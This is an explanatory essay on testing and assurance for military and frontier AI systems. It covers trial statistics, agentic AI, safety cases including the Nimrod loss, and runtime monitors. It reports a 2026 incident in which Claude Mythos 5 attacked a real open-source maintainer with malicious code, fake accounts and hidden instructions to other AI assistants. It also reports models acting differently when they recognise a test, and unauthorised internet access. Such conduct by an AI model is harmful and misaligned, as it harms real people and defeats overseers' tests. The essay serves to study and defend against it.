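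A designed experiment quickly shows testers which conditions cause trouble, but nine trials are too few to establish a low failure rate. It can also miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Defence testers adopted the method from civilian science, where Ronald Fisher worked out the early theory for crop experiments in the 1920s.

Simulation lets testers run an engagement millions of times, far more than live trials allow, and include cases too rare or dangerous to stage. But a simulated failure rate can't be assumed to hold for the real system until someone checks the simulation against reality. The DoD's manual for operational testers (2024) therefore requires them to validate any simulation that supplements live data, with particular attention to how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. The basic check is to run the same scenario live and in simulation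 and compare the results.

The live checks limit what the simulation can prove. Fifty comparisons without a serious disagreement show that the simulator is wrong in fewer than about 6% of such scenarios. A claim of one failure in a million depends mostly on the engineers' reasons for trusting the simulator in scenarios they haven't checked live, and those reasons are much stronger for a missile's flight than for an enemy's behaviour.

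Adversarial testers look for ways to make a system fail. The manual requires attacks on the AI itself, including poisoned training data and inputs altered to fool it. It also recommends fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. The results cannot give a failure rate, since the testers chose hard cases. They can reveal faults that random sampling would almost never find, which matters in war because an enemy also chooses situations deliberately.

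Operational testers also withhold an independent set of test data so that developers cannot tune the system to it. Under the DoD manual, this set must include examples both similar to and different from the training data, and it should grow over time.

These methods are sensible for a system that recognises tanks, but the documents that describe them do not cover a language-model agent that advises a headquarters. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

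### What AI agents do to the usual assumptions

The Pentagon is acquiring such agents anyway. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how far current methods could support such a promise.

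Researchers extracted 240 separate practices, such as a metric, a protocol or a required procedure, from 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly American, British and NATO ones. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. They worked out what each practice requires a tester to assume about the system and identified eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents.

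| What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent composes new sequences of actions as it works |
| They know its inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | The agent can acquire tools and subagents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory can carry over between runs |
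| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Accumulated memory changes behaviour without any new software version |
| Its objective stays fixed | The agent breaks goals into parts and reorders its priorities |
| Tested parts behave predictably when combined | One agent's free-form output becomes another's input |
| An operator can supervise it | The agent may act too fast, or on too many things, for a person to follow |

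The assumptions about repeated trials and lasting results correspond to conditions of the trial-count formula. Runs become dependent when memory persists from one to the next. Randomness within a run does not itself create dependence, because two runs that start from identical states can be independent even if they take different paths. Testers could wipe the memory before every trial, but then they would be testing a different system from the one that has been on duty for a month.

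In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains the shared picture of ships, aircraft and submarines for a group of warships. It chooses which radars, acoustic sensors and allied reports to query based on where it judges the picture to be incomplete. When testers change a condition, such as the number of contacts, the agent may also change which sensors it consults. If the picture gets worse, testers cannot easily tell whether the new condition or the different sensors caused it.

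The agent also hands the picture from one watch to the next, and the relieving officer can't tell its inferences from the observations. If it mistakes a contact for a fishing boat on Monday, by Thursday that error may affect how it interprets everything nearby. The software version has not changed, so no rule requires a retest, and the certificate still describes the agent as it was before it accumulated any memory.

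Testing agents separately can also miss dangers that arise when they are combined. An experiment cited by Richard and colleagues shows this, although it involved an attacker rather than a military headquarters. The attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Testing the combined system may be inconclusive too. In a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

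The study concludes that public methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe and effective. It finds several narrower claims that testing might support once the methods mature:

- The agent is trustworthy for a defined role and set of conditions, such as proposing supply routes in one theatre.
- Evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan from the agent's whole sequence of steps, even when its final answer looks acceptable.
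- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent can carry them out.
- Variation between repeated runs stays within a stated range.

These claims are useful because testers can verify that a rule blocks every order above a certain size, even though they cannot list everything an agent might do with access to a logistics network. For probabilistic guarantees, which state a minimum probability of compliance, the number of trials matters again because testers have to establish that probability.

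Judging whole sequences of steps is harder. Evaluators increasingly use a second language model as the judge, but the study cites work in which altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Such judges are therefore better for finding cases for human review than for certifying a system.

Testers have to collect some of the evidence after the system is fielded. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent made at certification and periodically give it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If the two respond differently, accumulated memory is a likely cause. Officials could also set an expiry date on test results and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

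The study has significant limits. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and did not run an agent through an operational test to confirm them. Classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps, and public documents underreport what experienced testers do informally. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and many of the remedies they discuss come from recent papers and are untried in military command. They also left assessing human supervision, perhaps the most important of the eight assumptions, to later work. The study makes a strong case that anyone who claims to have tested such an agent adequately must prove it, but it does not show how often the agents would fail.

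### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Testing also assumes that a system does not behave differently because it is being tested. The eight assumptions leave this one out, and weapons testers have rarely needed to state it. A missile flies the same way over a test range as over a battlefield, apart from physical differences that engineers can measure. People can build machines that violate the assumption, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A language model can also behave differently during a test without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about AI testing and it can recognise the signs of a test.

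Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, reduces the number of trials that provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Suppose the model recognises the test in a share a of n trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − a) × n trials are informative. If a is 80%, only 599 of the 2,995 clean trials count, and the tester has ruled out a failure rate of one in 200 instead of one in 1,000.

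CNAS notes that on some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. A model's statements are an imperfect measure of what it recognises, so the true share could be higher or lower. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness and the behaviour changed as a result.

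The best-documented case of 2026 shows that the distortion can also work in the opposite direction. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. Its staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these cases, in 43 runs.

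In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. It failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

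*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested for AISI whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones. The researchers returned the model to the moment before the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary and works from that. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses of its tools. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

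After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which plenty of human programmers keep. AISI's researchers call this "motivated reasoning". The gap between the model's answers and its actions supports that description, because correcting the belief did not stop the behaviour.

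Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the wording of the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which made no attacks in these runs. But it mentioned more often in its reasoning that its alignment might be under evaluation, and it generally held back when it did. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In earlier, fully simulated tests, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks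 in simulations* (2026) had found that the model attacked more often than two previous OpenAI models.

A model may behave better than it would in use if it recognizes a likely test of its alignment, but worse if it treats its targets as simulated. A tester who sees signs of test awareness therefore cannot simply assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

AISI's researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, and some models state that they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. A model that misbehaves only in apparent simulations is still dangerous if it is bad at telling them from reality.

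Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). This is reassuring to the extent that the models took the tests for real work. AISI's follow-up on Mythos 5 has a similar weakness because it was also run in simulation, but its conclusions are firmer because the original attack took place outside simulation.

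### What weapons testers and AI evaluators can teach each other

AI evaluators could start by adopting the safety practices of a firing range. Weapons testers keep people out of the danger area because they do not yet know how the weapon will behave. AISI (2026) draws the same lesson for AI testing, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Evaluators could also check their environments as carefully as their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Validating a simulation before relying on it, as militaries do, should catch some of these errors. It would also lead evaluators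 to compare simulated tasks with records of actual use, which is the most direct way to find out whether a model can tell them apart.

Evaluators should state what a clean result rules out. If all 43 of AISI's Mythos 5 runs had been free of unsanctioned actions, they would have shown only that the rate of such actions was below about 7%. Evaluators can often do thousands of runs, but they should vary the scenarios as well as repeat them, because ten scenarios run 300 times each are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

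Weapons testers could learn from how AISI returned Mythos 5 to the moment of decision. Suppose a simulated system reaches a dangerous decision once in 1,000 runs and then chooses wrongly one time in ten. Ordinary runs would produce about one failure in every 10,000. A few thousand runs would let testers estimate how often the system reaches the decision, and a few hundred restarts from that point would show how often it chooses wrongly. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall failure rate with much less testing. The technique works only for dangers that somebody has already found, so it complements adversarial testing.

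AI evaluators can keep far more complete records than testers can on a live-fire range. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. Weapons testers who work with language models will need records like these, because a model's final recommendation may look fine even when the steps behind it were flawed.

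A realistic military test environment is probably the most useful thing defence agencies and AI evaluators could build together. CNAS recommends one modelled on cyber ranges, the closed networks on which security teams practise attack and defence, and notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. Defence agencies have the command systems, procedures and old exercise data that would make the environment convincing, and AI evaluators know which details reveal to a model that it is being tested.

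## What is an assurance case, and did AI developers take it from defence?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Test results alone are not enough, because someone must still explain why success on a test range justifies confidence in the field. British defence has expected such explanations from its contractors for decades. Since 2024, AI researchers have been trying to write them for frontier models.

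### The parts of a case

Most British accounts of assurance cases, including the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, follow Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York. In these accounts, the claim in an assurance case states what must be true of the system. The evidence is what engineers have learned about the system through testing, analysis, simulation or observation. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. The context specifies who will use the system, where and for what. Kelly holds that nobody can argue that a system is safe without specifying this context.

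Kelly's main complaint is that engineers neglect the argument. They collect test reports and leave the reader to work out how the reports relate to the requirement. The manual compares this to a defence lawyer who hands the jury a box of exhibits without explaining what they show.

A careful case also lists the doubts that would defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. Some would show that the claim is false, and others only that the evidence does not support it. The second kind is easier to miss because every test report can still be accurate.

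### A drone that must stay inside its area

Suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone that must not leave a training area. The top claim might be that the drone will cross the boundary on fewer than one flight in 1,000. The context would specify the software version, a top speed of 20 metres per second, light winds, a trained crew and satellite navigation free of interference.

The designers draw an inner fence on the drone's map, 100 metres inside the real boundary. When the drone reaches this fence it brakes to a hover. The distance it needs is

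d = e + vt + v²/(2a)

where e is the largest error in its estimated position, v is its speed over the ground, t is the delay before braking and a is its deceleration. With an error of 15 metres, a delay of one second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 15 + 20 + 50 = 85 metres. That leaves 15 metres to spare.

The argument is that the drone can leave the area only if it miscalculates its position, brakes too late or too weakly, or has the wrong boundary in its memory. Each possibility needs a smaller claim with its own evidence.

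| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence counts | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone knows its position to within 15 metres | Comparison with surveyed points | Troops will use the same receiver | An enemy transmits false satellite signals |
| It starts braking within one second | Timed flights into the fence | The flights used the final software | Other tasks slow the processor |
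| It stops within 50 metres | Braking trials at top speed | The drone carried its full load | A tailwind raises its speed over the ground |
| The crew loads the right boundary | Observed drills | Ordinary soldiers did the loading | A tired crew reuses yesterday's file |

To check the whole argument, testers fly the drone 2,995 times and record no crossings, which is enough to support the top claim at 95% confidence. Two ordinary changes would still invalidate the case.

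One is wind, since a tailwind of 10 metres per second raises the drone's speed over the ground to 30. Even if it brakes just as hard, it needs 15 + 30 + 112.5 = 157.5 metres to stop, so it can overshoot the boundary by more than 50 metres. The braking trials are still accurate, but only for a lower ground speed.

The other is a false satellite signal, which can make the drone's receiver show a position in the middle of the area when the drone has already left. If the testers counted crossings from the drone's own log, the evidence is weaker still, because the log and the fence rely on the same receiver. The log would show no crossing, and another 10,000 flights would not help. Tracking the drone by radar would correct the count, but using the drone near an enemy would also require trials with false signals, a second means of navigation or a narrower claim.

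Richard and colleagues see this same step, arguing from test evidence to use in the field, as the main weakness in testing military AI agents.

The list of causes can also be incomplete. For example, a gust could carry off a drone with a dead motor, which the table doesn't cover. Finding missing causes is the hardest part of the work, and the people who fly and repair the machine are usually the most likely to find them.

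### Where the method came from

Britain's safety cases began in the nuclear industry. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Windscale reactor fire of the late 1950s first among the accidents that made hazardous industries rethink how they managed safety. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 then introduced licences that required safety cases. Windscale's reactors made plutonium for British bombs, but the licensing system developed around civil power stations.

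Most other British workplaces still followed detailed rules, which officials usually wrote after an accident to prevent a repeat. A 1974 act set general goals instead, and hazardous industries gradually began using safety cases to show how they met those goals. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases offshore. In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* listed military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that required safety cases.

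The Ministry of Defence wrote the idea into Defence Standard 00-56, which first appeared in 1991. Under the standard's definition, a safety case must provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Military Aviation Authority says organisations that use safety cases have widely adopted that wording or something close to it.

The current edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), mainly changed "should" to "shall" throughout, so that contractors could not treat requirements as advice. Risks to life must be as low as reasonably practicable. For most risks, this means following good practice and then adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Intolerable risks must be reduced whatever the cost. Contractors supply analysis and evidence,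 but only designated accountable people can judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Defence also changed the scope and ownership of the assurance case. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part, which works because airliners fly in stable and well-understood conditions. Military aircraft perform dangerous tasks in changing environments, so the Military Aviation Authority wants one argument, with one owner, that covers the aircraft, its crew and its surroundings. This approach suits AI agents, whose risks also depend heavily on where and how people use them.

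Two groups gave the argument a standard written form. Adelard, a London consultancy, developed a layout of claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard's *Safety and assurance cases* records that the nuclear industry funded the firm's manual and that Adelard also helped shape the early defence standards. Researchers at York developed goal structuring notation, a diagram in which boxes for claims branch downwards until each branch ends in evidence. They combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument with methods for breaking software requirements into goals. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the first industrial trials involved Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register, Logica and York Software Engineering, which between them did both military and civil work.

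### The loss of Nimrod XV230

British Aerospace became part of BAE Systems, which later wrote most of the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, the best-known safety case to have failed. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Helmand, Afghanistan. Fire broke out in a bay low in the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

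The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay. There it met a pipe that carried very hot air from the engines. Designers had installed the pipe in about 1969. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through it during flight, and in about 1989 they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment.

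If that account is right, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve and the pipe both worked as designed, but they were dangerously close together. Testing each part separately would probably have missed the problem. A safety case ought to catch this kind of fault, because its authors have to consider what could go wrong in the whole system.

Regulations introduced in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, the ministry's project team wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, citing the review, reports that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Some of the safety case's statements about the bay where the fire started could have been checked by going to look at an aircraft.

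| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such equipment |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 a coupling leaked about once a fortnight on operational aircraft |

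The process was no better. According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, hazard H73, was in both groups. The company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

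The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had no part in the case, and very few knew it existed. They would have known that the pipe stayed hot in flight and that the couplings leaked.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. People who assumed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for hazards, so the task became filling in forms. He judged that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He also thought that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 should have been taken as a warning.

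Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but improve them. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called them invaluable when people use them properly. His review recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for front-line crews, and the new name "risk case", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The ministry still uses the old name. He also distrusted the diagrams, some of which were several yards long. Putting the claim that the system is safe in the top box can lead people to fill in the boxes below until they reach that answer.

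Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail, but not how often safety cases prevent accidents, and safety researchers lack good evidence on that. *Safety Cases*, a paper on whether the method works, treats as an open question which kinds of study could measure its benefits.

### Machine learning

York's best-known later contribution is AMLAS, guidance on building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as part of a programme funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity.

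The method has six stages, and each produces a piece of the argument. Suppose the drone from the earlier example gets a neural network that estimates its position from camera images when satellite signals fail. Engineers first define the network's job and its place in the drone. Next they turn the drone's safety requirement into one for the network, such as a position error below 15 metres over farmland in daylight. They justify the training data, then the choice of model and the way they trained it. They verify the trained network on data that the training team has not used. Finally they show that the network still meets its requirement on the drone, and that the drone responds safely when the network fails to meet it.

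This is more useful than checking the network's code, but AMLAS only works for a component with a defined function. For a camera that estimates position, engineers can define what counts as an error. Nobody can do that for everything a general-purpose model might do, so people who write assurance cases for frontier models have to choose a particular danger and use.

### Safety cases for frontier models

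In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which sorts the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust.

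The argument from inability is the easiest to support today, and Britain's AISI helped to work it out in detail. In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at AISI, published a template for arguing that a model cannot add unacceptably to cyberattacks. A developer lists ways attackers might use the model, derives test tasks from each, specifies how much help the model gets in them, and links the results back to the original risk. The template uses Adelard's layout of claims, arguments and evidence. Its weak points are much like the drone's. The list of attack routes may be incomplete, and real attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did.

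Arguing that a capable model would choose to behave well is much harder. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI published in May 2025, shows what such an argument might require. The sketch covers only an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debates in which a second AI system points out flaws in its answers for a judge. The hope is that honest answers are easier to defend than false ones.

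The sketch rests on four claims:

- training has made the agent good at debate;
- an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- it will not become much less honest while in use;
- the company's work can tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which a high score in training does not establish. An agent might win debates by exploiting a weakness in the judge. It might also never try its best dishonest strategies during training, so training could not correct them. The argument therefore needs some guarantee that training explores enough of what the agent could do, and nobody yet knows how to provide one for a large model. The sketch presents the whole argument as conditional on open research, which makes it more useful than a confident case would be because it identifies which missing result would matter.

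### Developers' risk reports

Anthropic has gone furthest towards publishing such arguments about models it already runs. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of its models' autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an external one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on unredacted drafts.

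In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of deployment had passed without a major incident. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research and development. METR had read the evidence and reported what was wrong with the case, which QinetiQ had failed to do for the Nimrod.

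Everyone involved with Nimrod took false assurance from its thirty quiet years, so an argument that relies on weeks without an incident deserves some suspicion. Time in service is real evidence against frequent failures, but only weak evidence against rare ones, or against harm from a model that has not yet had a good opportunity to cause it.

Anthropic's next report, at 186 pages, covered February to July 2026. In it, the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. The Nimrod case had described protection that did not exist, and nobody corrected it before the fire, whereas Anthropic at least found and published its own error.

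Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research and development as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to rud.is. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure them.

Saturated tests weaken what the 2024 proposal would call an argument from inability. A test that models nearly always pass can no longer show what they are unable to do, so developers have to rely more on the arguments from control and good behaviour.

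### How much of this came from defence?

There is good evidence that AI developers borrowed the method. The 2024 proposals use its established name, and the cyber template uses Adelard's layout. People also brought the method to AI. Heidy Khlaaf worked at Adelard when she co-wrote a 2020 report on verifiable claims about AI with researchers from OpenAI and many other organisations.

AI's use of safety cases traces back mostly to civil industry. Bloomfield and Bishop, in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, credit the nuclear industry with a major influence on how engineers assure safety-related computer systems. A nuclear safety research programme paid for the work behind their 1998 paper, according to its funding note. The people who brought safety cases into frontier AI came mainly from AI research and policy. Geoffrey Irving, who has led much of AISI's research and co-wrote the debate sketch,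 had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and helped invent debate as a training method in 2018.

Although defence copied the method, it also contributed a widely used definition, large and steady demand for safety cases, some of the companies that first tried York's notation, and, in the Nimrod Review, the most thorough public study of how a case goes wrong. Without military demand the method would very probably still exist, since nuclear regulators and offshore inspectors needed it, but it might be less precise about context and ownership. These judgments rest on published papers and funding notes, which would not reveal informal influence, such as engineers moving from defence contractors to AI companies.

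### Has AI safety kept the words and lost the standards?

Some safety engineers think AI developers borrowed too little. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering but drop the risk thresholds that made it meaningful. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

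Their argument starts with who decides how safe is safe enough. They take their answer from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy experts should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. Once a limit exists, a safety case can show whether a system meets it.

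Khlaaf and Myers West argue that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set its targets for safeguards. That lets the company choose the standard for its own product. They also object to claims such as that a model does not attempt to "strategically undermine" its developer's safety measures, because nobody has defined the terms or quantified the claim. Industrial engineers, by contrast, grade a protective system by how often it may fail when called on. The lowest grade allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and the highest between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

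A third objection, from Khlaaf and Myers West, is that it is a mistake to infer from general benchmarks that a language model is fit to help with targeting. They compare this with aviation, where authorities certify each type of aircraft against requirements for that type, and no test exists for vehicles in general. They also fear that military officials who see the words "safety case" will assume that a system has met defence standards when it has not.

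The best reply is that a precise failure rate for a frontier model would often be invented, because such rates come from long experience with similar parts and frontier models have no such record. Nimrod's safety case included a precise figure for leaking couplings, and it was badly wrong. Defence engineers accept that software has the same problem, and MIL-STD-882E assesses software risk without a likelihood of failure. Britain's test of reasonable practicability depends as much on good practice and judgment as on arithmetic.

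Defenders of AI safety cases can also answer the complaint that alignment concerns a system's intent rather than its hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves define safety as preventing harm "including due to the system intent itself". A model that attacks a real software project during a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026, is a hazard by that definition. A list of component failures would probably not have included it. The better proposals also specify a context, as the debate sketch does with its research agent.

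The lack of good failure data explains why Anthropic rates a risk as "low" instead of giving a rate, but not why Anthropic should be the one to decide that "low" is acceptable. British defence contractors are not allowed to make that decision about their own products. Even without better data, a government could take the decision away from AI developers by defining the outcomes it will not accept and appointing someone outside the company to judge whether the argument that they will not happen is good enough.

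## Can a simple monitor keep a complex controller safe?

Developers who can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm may instead argue that something outside the model would stop it. Engineers have a well-developed version of this argument, called runtime assurance, for machines that move. A simple, trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller before the machine reaches an unsafe state. The safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller can be a human pilot or a neural network that nobody understands.

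### How the takeover works

The primary controller is designed to fly or drive the machine as well as possible, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller performs a simple, reliable maneuver, such as braking to a halt or flying in a level circle. The monitor tracks the machine and the primary controller's commands, and switches control to the backup when the next command would take the machine past its safe limits.

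"Too far" has an exact meaning. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, start from the set C of all states that break no rule at this moment. For a car driving towards a wall, C contains every state in which it has not yet hit the wall. One of those states has the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule, but no brakes can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set, the states from which the backup can still recover:

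R = { x : φ(t, x) is in C for every t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and φ(t, x) is the state it would reach after t seconds if the backup took over now. R is the recoverable set.

Since no computer can simulate the backup forever, the monitor can simulate it for a fixed time and check that the machine breaks no rule during that time and ends in a state that engineers know the backup can maintain indefinitely. Examples include a car being parked or an aircraft circling at a safe height.

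Before passing on a command, the monitor computes every state the machine could be in by the next check. If all of them are in R, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over. A machine that starts in R stays there, because the monitor passes only commands that keep it in R, and the backup, if it takes over while the machine is in R, also keeps it there. Since R lies within C, the machine never breaks the rule.

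That argument does not depend on which commands the primary controller issues. Engineers must fully verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, along with the sensors and the model of the machine that these rely on. They must also ensure that the primary controller cannot tamper with any of these parts.

Relying on a verified monitor avoids a problem with counting trials, where every change to the system can reset the count to zero. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace or retrain the primary controller without verifying the monitor again. Civil aviation also expects the worst failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

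The guarantee covers only the rules that define C, so Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The vehicle is in the recoverable set if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

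d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration. It travels 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres before the brakes work and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while they slow it down, so the monitor must act at least 44 metres from the obstacle. At 45 metres, the primary controller may keep control for another twentieth of a second.

Each assumption behind the 44 metres can be wrong, some more expensively than others.

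| Assumption that changes | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 44 m |
| The primary controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay | 46.5 m |
| The range sensor may read up to 3 m too long | 47 m on the sensor |
| The road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s² | 70.7 m |
| The obstacle is moving towards the vehicle at 10 m/s | 86 m |

If the sensor overstates the distance by 3 metres and the monitor has no margin for that error, the monitor acts when the obstacle is actually 41 metres away. After the delay, the vehicle has 37 metres left but needs 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. An extra 3 metres of margin would prevent the collision.

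The wrong braking assumption is worse. On the wet road, a monitor that acts at 44 metres leaves 40 metres for braking. The vehicle reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 40), or about 12.6 metres per second, with 40% of its original kinetic energy. The monitor worked exactly as its designers had proved it would, but the proof assumed a braking rate too high for the wet road.

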